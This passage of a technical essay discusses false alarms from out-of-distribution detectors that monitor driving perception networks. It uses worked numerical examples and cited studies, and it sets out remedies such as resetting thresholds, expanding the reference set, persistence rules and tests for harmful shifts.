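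Kamoi and Kobayashi measured shifted images, not false alarms on ordinary ones, so applying their result to benign variation is an inference. The inference is also weaker for a driving network. A rare class, such as trams, adds little to the total variance of street scenes, so the directions that encode it may be among those with the least variance. Movement along these directions may matter a great deal when a tram appears.

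A false alarm can come from variation along low-variance components that the network doesn't use. To check for this, an engineer can calculate each component's share of the score, $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, for each alarm. If a few low-variance components supply most of the total, the engineer can reset the activations to their mean values along those components and rerun the remaining layers. If the detected cars and lanes stay the same, the network wasn't using the variation that set off the alarm.

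### Choosing the detector on the wrong test

Designers choose a layer, a score and a threshold with little guidance from theory. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) states that its methods are largely generic and don't specify which layer to monitor. Designers therefore often try several options on corrupted images or a second dataset and keep the one that best separates these from the original data.

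Suppose the scores from two layers, A and B, are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar frames, and the designer sets each threshold to flag 1% of those frames. Corrupted images raise the average score by 4 in layer A and 3 in layer B. An ordinary winter raises it by 1 in layer A and 0.2 in layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on corrupted images | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted images flagged | 95% | 75% |
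| Winter frames flagged | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| Flagged frames per hour in winter | 3,300 | 600 |

The designer would choose layer A based on either of the first two rows, and would get more than five times as many flagged frames in winter. The shifts here are invented, but experiments on still pictures show that common tests favour detectors that respond to appearance.

In early evidence from 2022 and 2023, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* used a network that reads handwritten digits and kept only the mean and spread of each channel in its first layer. These statistics capture style, such as contrast and texture, and have little to do with which digit is shown. A detector based on them alone separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.79% and from photographs of places with an AUROC of 99.96%. It beat every established method, so a detector can pass this kind of test with little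 information about the objects.

The same study then counted photographed house numbers and scanned postcodes as familiar, since they also show digits. The AUROC of a detector that used the classifier's confidence to separate digits from letters fell from 88.77% to 32.54%. An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually ranked digits in a new style as stranger than letters. The AUROC of a detector that used the Mahalanobis distance fell to 79.10%.

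Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. They tested how well detectors for a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object recognised new kinds, then repeated the test after adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known kinds to the familiar set. For most methods, the AUROC on the harder new kinds fell by more than ten points. Using the classifier's confidence as the detector, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The method with the smallest drop fell from 72.85% to 66.17%.

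*ImageNet-OOD* compared altered pictures of known objects with unaltered pictures of new ones. The new pictures came from 637 classes, chosen by hand to differ from the familiar ones in content but hardly at all in style. The table shows how often a detector scored the altered known object as more unusual than the new object, averaged over 13 networks.

| Score | Corrupted pictures | Art and other renditions | Sketches |
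|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 45% | 52% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 63% | 74% |

Both scores that measure distances between activations reacted more to a change of style than to a new kind of object. In one example, the classifier still identified an ostrich correctly with 98% confidence after the picture was zoomed in. A detector that combines activations and class scores ranked the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the pictures of new kinds of object, but the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

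The study also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. Because these networks had not been trained on any pictures, the detectors should have done no better than chance. They did perform at chance on new kinds of object, but they confidently flagged blurred pictures and scored noisy ones as familiar. Some of a detector's response to blur therefore comes from the structure of the network rather than from training.

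Choosing directions by their performance on a test also ties the detector to the shift in that test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment on one network that kept only the 32 directions best suited to spotting the new objects in *ImageNet-OOD*. This made the Mahalanobis distance better at detecting those objects but significantly worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The best directions depend on the shift, which a car maker doesn't know in advance.

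*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* also reports that the colour of the test objects can change the result. The study compared 40 methods in 3,795 settings on skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory parts, but not on driving images. A detector attached to a network that detects reddish skin lesions picked up red ink marks much more easily than black ones. Across the skin photographs, when the added object's colour was unlike that of the lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that read hidden layers and 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output.

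The study attributes this to the variance of the activations. Colour differences between the marks lay mostly along directions in which familiar activations already varied a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in those directions. A detector can therefore overreact to a harmless change in a low-variance direction and miss a large change in a high-variance one. In the X-ray test, the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and added small squares to the test images. The detector found bright squares more easily when the training images had normal, bright hearts, and dark squares more easily when the hearts were darkened.

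If the effect carries over to roads, a network trained to find white lane lines may react more to fresh white paint than to a change in the colour of the verge. The study did not test this. It measured how well detectors find hard-to-detect marks, and a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold could behave differently.

Some detectors are designed to respond to changes in appearance. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) describe one they built to notice changes in lighting, camera and sensor quality by modeling the fine detail of an image given its coarse content. It works on images rather than activations, and they evaluated it on synthetic corruptions. Such a detector may be a good way to find a failing camera, but it is likely to react when an update changes how the camera sharpens its pictures. Viviers and colleagues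 note that even resizing an image can significantly alter its fine detail.

A detector's results on synthetic changes can also differ from its results on real ones. Keser and colleagues' detector flagged every image with computed rain but only 65% of ACDC's rain images. An engineer can check whether a test has picked the wrong detector by ranking the candidates twice, once by AUROC on the shifted images and once by false alarms on ordinary held-out drives. If the detectors that separate the shifted images best also raise the most false alarms, the test is a poor basis for choosing one. Another check is to run the detector on a copy of the network with random weights. If it still separates the shifted images well, they differ from the familiar ones in ways that can be detected without any learned knowledge of driving.

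### The road changes after the threshold is set

A threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate on the drives used to set it, but roads, traffic and vehicles keep changing. Suppose the scores on familiar driving are Gaussian and their mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. A detector that flags 1% of frames at the start will flag 2.1% after three months, 4.2% after six and 13% after a year. At ten frames a second, that is an increase from 360 flagged frames an hour to nearly 4,700, even though the change in any one month is too small to notice.

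Some of these changes are seasonal, such as low winter sun and wet leaves, so a reference set that covers a full year can include them. Others, such as new traffic signs, a scratched lens or a different mix of vehicles, accumulate, so a fixed reference set becomes less representative each year.

Hodge and colleagues treat tracking gradual change as a separate task, in which a monitor follows the data as a whole over time instead of judging each input. They expect such change to require at least more training data, and probably full retraining. They also write that distribution shifts significantly degrade a model's accuracy whatever their time scale. This is too strong as a general rule, because the two weeks of road tests compared by Lu and colleagues differed measurably while the share of uncomfortable rides stayed almost the same. An engineer should measure the network's errors before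 retraining it.

A detector's score alone won't identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors on one familiar set of images and several kinds of shifted images, including flipped images, adversarial attacks, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated most shifted images from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily. Accuracy dropped markedly when the task was to identify the kind of shift from the scores, even with a classifier trained for the purpose.

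Records of where and when alarms occurred help to identify their cause. If one vehicle's alarm rate rises while the others stay the same, the likely cause is its lens, windscreen or camera mounting. If all vehicles raise alarms on the same stretch of road, the road has probably changed. If the rate rises everywhere overnight, a software update may be the cause. Replaying the original test drives through the current software helps to separate these explanations. Because the recordings are the same, a higher alarm rate on them means that the network, the image processing or the detector has changed.

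### Markings, light and new vehicles traced through a detector

This example uses a distance detector that reads ten units and averages each unit's activation over 2,048 positions in the image. The units vary independently, and the threshold is again 18.3. The invented activations below show how each change would affect the score.

Repainted lane lines can trigger a false alarm. If lines cover 5% of the positions in an image, and a unit's activation there is 2 on worn paint and 4 on fresh paint, repainting raises the unit's average over the image from 0.1 to 0.2. If the unit's standard deviation over the reference frames is 0.03, this rise adds 11.1 to the squared distance. The other nine units add about 9, so the total is about 20 and the detector flags the frame. If the reference set had included enough fresh paint to raise the standard deviation to 0.05, the same rise would add only 4,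 and the frame would pass.

The detector alarms here because the reference set has too few examples, so its activations vary very little along one direction. The alarm could last for the whole length of the repainted road, or stop and start as other vehicles cover the lines.

A lower sun changes the light at every position, so averaging over positions doesn't dilute the change. If it moves all ten units by 1.5 standard deviations each, the average score rises from 10 to 32.5, and the distance detector flags about 93% of such frames. A min-max monitor built from 10,000 independent Gaussian reference frames has ranges that reach almost four standard deviations on either side, and it would flag only about 9% of the same frames. It flags fewer because it checks each unit separately, while the distance detector adds up small movements across units.

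How much a change in light affects the activations depends on the network, since many networks rescale their activations, which removes part of the effect of a uniform brightening. Glare affects one part of the image more than the rest, so rescaling removes less of its effect.

A new vehicle model can trigger an alarm when it is close. Suppose its unfamiliar shape changes one unit's activation by 2 at the positions it covers, and the unit has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the car is far ahead and covers 1% of the positions, the average moves by 0.02, which adds 0.04 to the score. When it stops directly in front and covers 20% of the positions, the average moves by 0.4, which adds 16, and the detector flags the frame. The alarm continues for as long as the vehicle stays behind it.

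A detector that scores each detected object separately doesn't benefit from averaging, so it can react to a new car model at any distance. If 500 cars an hour pass through its view and one in 1,000 is a new model, one will appear every two hours on average. Flagging each of them would alone produce four times as many false alarms as the starting limit allows.

Researchers have measured only parts of these three chains. The best evidence for light comes from the race track, where small changes during the day set off Cheng's monitor, but the link to light was Cheng's own explanation. For new vehicles, Nitsch and colleagues show one unfamiliar car that their detector accepted, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. The tests on public driving datasets don't sort roads by the age of their paint, so the claim that repainted lines cause alarms rests on the calculation above and on experiments with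 sketches and web pictures. A builder can measure all three by driving the same route before and after repainting and at noon and sunset, and by gathering frames that show vehicle models launched after the reference set was collected.

### When the variation harms perception

Some apparent false alarms are correct responses to a classifier's errors. When Zhang and colleagues widened the set of pictures they counted as familiar, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 54.35%, so it misclassified more than half of the added pictures. Their standard counts every flag on these pictures as a mistake, but more than half would be justified if flags were judged by whether the classifier's output was wrong.

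In the ink test on skin photographs, purple pen marks lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ones by nine, though an observer might call a mark beside a lesion irrelevant. The detectors also tended to detect these colours less well than red. Across ink colours, the drop in accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

*ImageNet-OOD* tested how well scores separate pictures that a network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, counting every new kind of object as an error. When the known objects appeared as sketches, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 51.0%, barely above chance, compared with 76.8% for the classifier's confidence. On pictures with art and other renditions, the AUROCs were 58.4% and 76.1%. In these tests, an unusual activation is poor evidence of an error. But confidence can't simply replace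 the distance for driving, where the related output scores that Keser and colleagues tried were mostly close to chance.

The same kind of change on a road can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. Fresh lane markings are easy to follow on clean asphalt, but after roadworks the old markings may still show beside them, and a network may follow the wrong pair. A new car model with ordinary proportions should cause no trouble, but a three-wheeled delivery vehicle might not look like any class the network was trained to recognize.

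Engineers can check for harm by comparing the network's error rate on flagged and unflagged frames within each condition, and then comparing the conditions. Suppose the network makes a relevant error on 2% of frames in ordinary light and 6% in low sun, and the detector flags 1,000 frames in low sun. About 60 of them contain an error. If the agreed limit for any condition is 5%, the labelling rule counts all 1,000 flags as justified, because the network's 6% error rate in low sun exceeds the limit. If the limit is 10%, the roughly 940 error-free frames count as false flags, although the detector and the recordings are the same.

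## Lowering the rate and what it costs

The five main ways to lower the false-alarm rate all make the detector flag less, and some of what it no longer flags may be hazards. Each method should therefore be tested for both alarms per hour on ordinary drives and detections on a fixed set of recorded hazards. That set should contain real recordings in which the perception network erred beyond the written tolerance or the situation called for a response, and none of them should be used to fit the detector.

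### Resetting the threshold on unseen drives

The simplest way to lower the false-alarm rate is to raise the threshold. The engineer increases it while replaying ordinary drives that were not used to build the reference set, until the alarm rate meets the limit for the intended response. This works whatever causes the false alarms, as long as those causes also appear in the replayed drives. However, the detector then misses every hazard that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

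Suppose scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 on familiar frames, 3 on frames with a faint hazard such as thin mist, and 5 on frames with an obvious one such as mud on the lens. The alarm column is based on an assumed ten frames a second and 20 flagged frames per alarm.

| Familiar frames flagged | Threshold | False alarms an hour | Faint-hazard frames flagged | Obvious-hazard frames flagged |
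|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 18 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.18 | 24% | 90% |
| 0.007% | 3.81 | 0.125 | 21% | 88% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% removes 99% of the false flags and about two-thirds of the flags on the faint hazard, but few of the flags on the obvious one. A hazard that lasts for many frames has several chances to cross the threshold, so more than 24% of faint hazards would raise at least one alarm. The gain would be smaller than if the frames were independent, because neighbouring frames are similar.

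The alarm column is optimistic because a higher threshold also shortens each run of flagged frames. If the average alarm shrinks from 20 frames to five, flagging 0.01% of frames gives 0.72 alarms an hour instead of 0.18. Choosing the threshold by counting alarms on the unseen drives is safer than counting frames. With 80 hours of such drives, a threshold that leaves three or four alarms gives about one every 24 hours, and a detector with that rate has a good chance of passing a later test against a limit of one every eight hours.

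Simulation results show a similar tradeoff at much higher false positive rates. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested monitors that compress a camera image, rebuild it and use the rebuilding error as the score. One version predicted 77% of the simulated car's failures at a false positive rate of 11%, and 55% at 5%. Another predicted 72% at 10%, and 59% at 5%. Even 5% is about 700 times the share in the last row of the table, which is too large a gap for extrapolating these results.

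When there are few recordings, the threshold can be set by fitting a curve to the scores and reading off its tail. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a Gamma distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, found that the scores of some monitors followed no known distribution even in ordinary driving, so they set the threshold in proportion to the highest score in the training data. This avoids assuming a distribution, but a single odd frame can then determine the threshold. For a 0.01% false-alarm rate, recording more data is better than fitting a curve, because the curve's tail is a guess about frames that barely appear in the recordings.

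### Adding benign recordings to the reference set

If the reference set has too few drives, the engineer can add recordings of the conditions that set off false alarms and refit the detector. In the earlier example of repainted lane lines, adding enough recordings of fresh paint raised one unit's standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.05, and the detector no longer flagged the frame. This is the most attractive remedy because it need not reduce detections elsewhere.

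Stocco and Tonella tried it in a driving simulator with three tracks. A network steered the car, and a separate monitor scored each camera image by its rebuilding error, so the monitor did not read activations. The update went as follows:

1. Drive the track in sunshine and score every frame.
2. For each flagged frame, check whether the car was driving well. One version of the check measured the distance from the ideal line, and another measured how much the steering network's answer varied when some of its units were switched off at random.
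3. If the car was driving well, count the flag as a likely false positive and keep the frame for retraining.
4. Retrain the monitor, giving more weight to frames with a large rebuilding error.
5. Set a new threshold.

The table shows results with the distance check. Each monitor compresses an image into 2 or 16 numbers. The false flags come from new sunny drives, scored at the old threshold. The last two columns show the share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted with three seconds' warning.

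| Monitor and track | False flags before | False flags after | Failures predicted before | Failures predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers, Lake | 167 | 59 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 numbers, Jungle | 178 | 119 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 numbers, Mountain | 124 | 3 | 61% | 74% |
| 16 numbers, Lake | 142 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 numbers, Jungle | 190 | 0 | 59% | 84% |
| 16 numbers, Mountain | 116 | 0 | 61% | 90% |

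The larger monitor's false alarms fell from an average of 149 per track to about three, and it predicted more failures. The smaller monitor's detection rate on the Jungle track fell from 36% to 28%, and it still raised 119 false alarms there.

These figures make the method look better than it is. The monitor was retested on the same tracks, in the same sunshine, as its new training frames, which is like testing on a real street just after adding that street to the reference set. The runs were also short. If each lasted about three minutes, as in the paper's examples, eight flagged frames on three tracks come to roughly 50 an hour, and the two zero counts together could not rule out a rate of 30 alarms an hour.

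Retraining can also make a monitor falsely flag frames it used to pass correctly. Stocco and Tonella's earlier method, which duplicated the new frames and dropped some old ones, caused many of these false flags. Weighting the frames caused fewer. Updating a min-max monitor can't cause them, because new frames never narrow its ranges.

The more serious danger is that a real hazard is added to the reference set. Stocco and Tonella warn that if the car drives acceptably on anomalous inputs, adding them makes the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. They saw no sign of this, but their tracks had no other traffic. On a real road, a car can stay in its lane while its network misses a stationary lorry ahead. Judging alarms by lane-keeping would then label a correct alarm as false and train the detector to ignore the hazard.

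Even correctly labelled frames can have this effect. Suppose that half-removed old lane markings beside the fresh ones move the same unit by 0.15, and that the network sometimes follows the wrong pair. Before the update, this shift adds 25 to the squared distance. The other nine units add about 9, so the total is 34, well above the threshold of 18.3. After the update, the shift adds only 9, the total falls to 18, and the detector misses about half of such frames. The update added only benign frames of fresh paint, but they widened the reference distribution along the unit that responds to this hazard.

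Having people label the flagged frames can protect against the first danger. *ASAT* (2025) updates a detector's score and threshold from human labels while keeping the false positive rate under a guaranteed limit. It assumes that the labels are correct. It covers new kinds of object but leaves changes such as noise or resolution, which are most of the shifts that occur in driving footage, for later work. Its guarantee also requires that the familiar data stay the same over time, and the paper suggests detecting changes and restarting after each one.

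Detectors may also need updating after software changes. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) tests a detector that monitors a vehicle's software services rather than its cameras. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52 after a real software update. After an operator triggered retraining, it rose to 0.65 on the new data and stayed at 0.69 on the old. F1 scores alone don't show how much of the recovery came from fewer false alarms.

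When the perception network changes, the stored activations are out of date, and the engineer has to run the reference recordings through the new network. This is impossible if only the activations were kept to save storage. Hodge and colleagues note that an alarm may lead to retraining the network and the detector and revising the safety case, so each refit requires documentation work in addition to computation.

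### Requiring several flagged frames in a row

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after, say, five consecutive flagged frames. If a detector flagged 1% of frames and flags were independent across frames, the chance of five in a row would be $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion. At ten frames a second, that would be about one false alarm in 280,000 hours.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if glare pushes one frame over the threshold, the next will probably be over it too. The table keeps the share of flagged frames at 1% and varies how long the false alarms last. The calculation assumes that an alarm has the same chance of ending at each frame.

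| Average alarm | False alarms an hour, no rule | Five frames in a row | Twenty frames in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | 180 | 11 | One in 2,900 hours |
| 20 frames | 18 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 100 frames | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The rule is very effective against flicker but does almost nothing against the long alarms that a tunnel, a wet road or a dirty lens produces. An engineer can tell in advance which case applies by plotting the lengths of the false alarms on held-out drives.

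The rule also delays correct alarms. At ten frames a second, the fifth flagged frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 12 m in that time. With a 20-frame rule, the car covers 57 m before the alarm. Suppose the detector first flags an obstacle 80 m ahead, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 64 m to stop. It stops 4 m short of the obstacle under the five-frame rule, but under the 20-frame rule it starts braking 23 m away and hits the obstacle at about 24 m/s.

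That assumes the detector flags every frame of the hazard. If it flags each frame independently with a probability of 75%, five in a row take 13 frames on average, or 39 m, because each unflagged frame restarts the count. Combining the rule with a strict threshold makes the wait much longer. At the 0.01% threshold in the first table, the detector flags 24% of faint-hazard frames, and five in a row take about three minutes on average. In real driving, flagged frames come in clusters, so the wait would vary far more than this, but an engineer who tunes the threshold and the rule separately can lose most of the faint hazards without noticing.

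Averaging the scores over time is less strict, since one low-scoring frame does not reset the average. Stocco and Tonella average over one second. Ayerdi and colleagues add up past scores with weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, with the largest weights on the most recent scores. The weights sum to more than 1, so the engineer has to set the threshold on the filtered scores. In the simulator test in *LSRE*, smoothing removed most of the flagged frames but still left hundreds an hour.

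The detectors with a guaranteed false-alarm rate combine frames over a sliding window, and longer windows lowered the false positive rate on both the simulated car and the small racing car with lidar. On the simulated car, the detector still caught every shifted run, but it reacted to snow more slowly than a competing detector because it had to wait for a full window. On the racing car, longer windows also lowered the share of crashes predicted.

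### Separate thresholds for day, night and rain

A single threshold gives very different false-alarm rates if ordinary scores differ between conditions. Suppose scores on ordinary frames average 0 by day, 1 at night and 1.5 in rain, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. A threshold that flags 1% of frames by day flags 9% at night and 20% in rain. Setting a threshold for each condition brings all three rates back to 1%, but the system then needs information about the current condition.

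The table shows what happens when it is wrong. A hazard raises the average score by 3 in every condition.

| Actual condition | Threshold in use | Ordinary frames flagged | Hazard frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 1% | 75% |
| Night | Day | 9% | 95% |
| Rain | Day | 20% | 99% |
| Day | Night | 0.04% | 37% |
| Day | Rain | 0.006% | 20% |

Using the day threshold at night produces a burst of alarms, which somebody will report. If the detector uses the rain threshold on a dry day, it misses four-fifths of the hazard frames, and no burst of alarms reveals the mistake. The system should therefore use the lowest of the candidate thresholds when it cannot determine the driving conditions.

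The signal that selects the threshold should come from a source other than the monitored camera, such as a clock, a light sensor or the wiper switch. If the system judges darkness from the image, mud on the lens could look like nightfall, and the system would relax the threshold just when the camera fails. Each of the other sources is also imperfect. For example, a clock can't detect the darkness of a tunnel, and drivers also use wipers to clear dirt.

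Each driving condition also needs its own drives. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per eight hours at night takes 24 alarm-free hours of night driving. If 15% of driving happens at night, a fleet has to record 160 hours of ordinary driving to collect them. Narrower conditions, such as rain at night, need far more.

There is little published support for this remedy. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues for the general principle that a detector should ignore changes that a known variable explains, and gives a change in the distribution of ages as its example. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that separate reference values may suit different driving scenarios. Stocco and Tonella's thresholds ranged from 253 on one track to 326 on another, but each track had its own monitor, so the difference doesn't show what thresholds a shared detector would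 need.

Raising the threshold is appropriate only in conditions the network handles well. If the network's error rate in rain exceeds the agreed limit, many of the alarms that a higher rain threshold removes were justified.

### Alarming only when a shift is likely to harm perception

The remaining remedy applies the output standard directly by testing whether the network's errors have increased, ignoring input changes that do not affect them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a test of this kind, but it needs the correct answer for each new input, even if only after a delay, and a moving car does not have those answers.

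Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the correct answers with predictions of the error. Their test has these steps:

1. Train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error from the input.
2. On other labelled data, choose two cut-offs, one for a high true error and one for a high predicted error. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of the inputs picked out by the second cut-off have a low true error, take the pair that catches the most high errors. In their toy example, the best pair caught 72%.
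3. In operation, predict the error for every input and track the share above the cut-off, averaged since the start.
4. Compute a lower bound for this running share that holds at all times at once, so that checking it after every input doesn't add false alarms.
5. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high errors in the labelled data, plus a tolerance.

Suppose a perception network makes a relevant error on 2% of frames, the upper bound on that rate is 2.3%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The alarm line is then 3.3%. If the second model catches 72% of the errors, as in the toy example, and a fifth of the frames it selects are not errors, it selects 1.8% of frames in normal driving. On a repainted road that the network handles well, the share stays near 1.8% and there is no alarm. If low sun triples the error rate to 6%, the share rises to about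 4.7%, and the alarm goes off once there are enough frames to be sure the share is above the line.

The second model misses some errors, so the network's true error rate could rise to about 4%, double its normal level, without the share crossing the line. The running average adds to the delay. After 100 hours of normal driving, it would take about 109 hours of low sun to bring the average up to 3.3%. An engineer could restart the test on each drive, but every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% and a drive lasts an hour, there could be up to one false alarm every 20 hours on average. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that a monitor can change its score and threshold repeatedly under one overall false-alarm guarantee if it budgets for every change beforehand. The test used a language model that looks up documents.

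Amoukou and colleagues tested their error predictors on tabular data, such as house prices and bicycle hire, not on images. They left parts of the data out of the main model's training and then gradually brought them back. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but caught between 40% and 90% of the high errors. The share of selections that were wrong was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

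The guarantee on false alarms assumes that inputs with a low true error but a high predicted error do not become more common in operation. Fresh lane paint could violate this assumption. If the second model reads activations and has learned to associate bright, high-contrast scenes with errors, a repainted road will increase the predicted errors even though the network still finds the lines accurately. The test would then raise the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

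A test based on errors can also miss a new hazard. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) trained a predictor of failures for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Yellow lines on one runway caused the steering network to fail, and the predictor missed most of these failures because no runway in its training data had yellow lines. A detector of unfamiliar activations might have flagged the lines. The predictor and its backup controller also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 updates a second.

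A small number of true labels makes the assumption unnecessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and a few human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the network's error rate on 10,000 frames is 5% by the automatic labels. On 200 frames that people also labelled, it is 6% by the automatic labels and 4% by the human ones. The corrected estimate is 5 + 4 − 6, or 3%. The guarantee against false alarms holds however poor the automatic labels are, though poor labels make the estimate noisier.

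Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, and mention driving only as a motivation. The method needs fresh human labels at every step, so a fleet operator would run it in the office on uploaded recordings. The operator could use it to decide whether a new season calls for retraining, but not whether a car should slow down now. The driving monitors that Keser and Knoll, and Yatbaz and colleagues, trained on labelled errors come closest to doing that second job, but their false-alarm rates per frame are still far too high for a warning.

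### The order in which to try them

The engineer should change one thing at a time, and after each change reset the threshold so that alarms per hour on held-out drives return to the limit for the response. Versions can then be compared directly by the number of hazards they catch.

1. Reset the threshold on unseen drives. This gives an honest baseline and costs only replay time. If the detector still catches nearly all the hazards, stop here.
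2. Add whole benign drives to the reference set, after a reviewer has checked them for perception errors, and refit. The number of hazards caught should rise. If it falls, compare the lost hazards with the drives just added. With a min-max monitor, the perturbation-tolerant version is worth trying at this stage.
3. Add a persistence rule if most of the remaining false alarms are short. Count a hazard as caught only if the alarm comes early enough for the response.
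4. Use separate thresholds if one condition supplies most of the alarms and the network's error rate there is normal. Run the hazard set again with the condition deliberately misjudged.
5. Add a test for harm last, because it needs labelled errors from the road. Include hazards of a kind that the error predictor never met in training.

Because the hazard recordings stay the same, if the number caught falls from 180 to 171 out of 200, someone can watch the particular hazards that are now missed. The result predicts the detection rate on new hazards less exactly, since 171 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 90%. The engineer should also keep a second hazard set, not used in tuning, for testing the final version.

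If the detector catches few hazards at the permitted alarm rate, it should only write to a log. With one false alarm every eight hours and one hazard every 1,000 hours, a detector that catches 95% of hazards is worth having if avoiding one hazard is worth tolerating more than about 130 false alarms. If it catches only 21%, as with the faint hazard in the first table, avoiding one must be worth tolerating about 600. The detector should also only log when the hazard set is too small to measure detections, and after a new camera or perception network is installed, until the engineer has repeated the replay. While logging, it can run at the loose 1% threshold, and its benign alarms provide recordings for the next refit.
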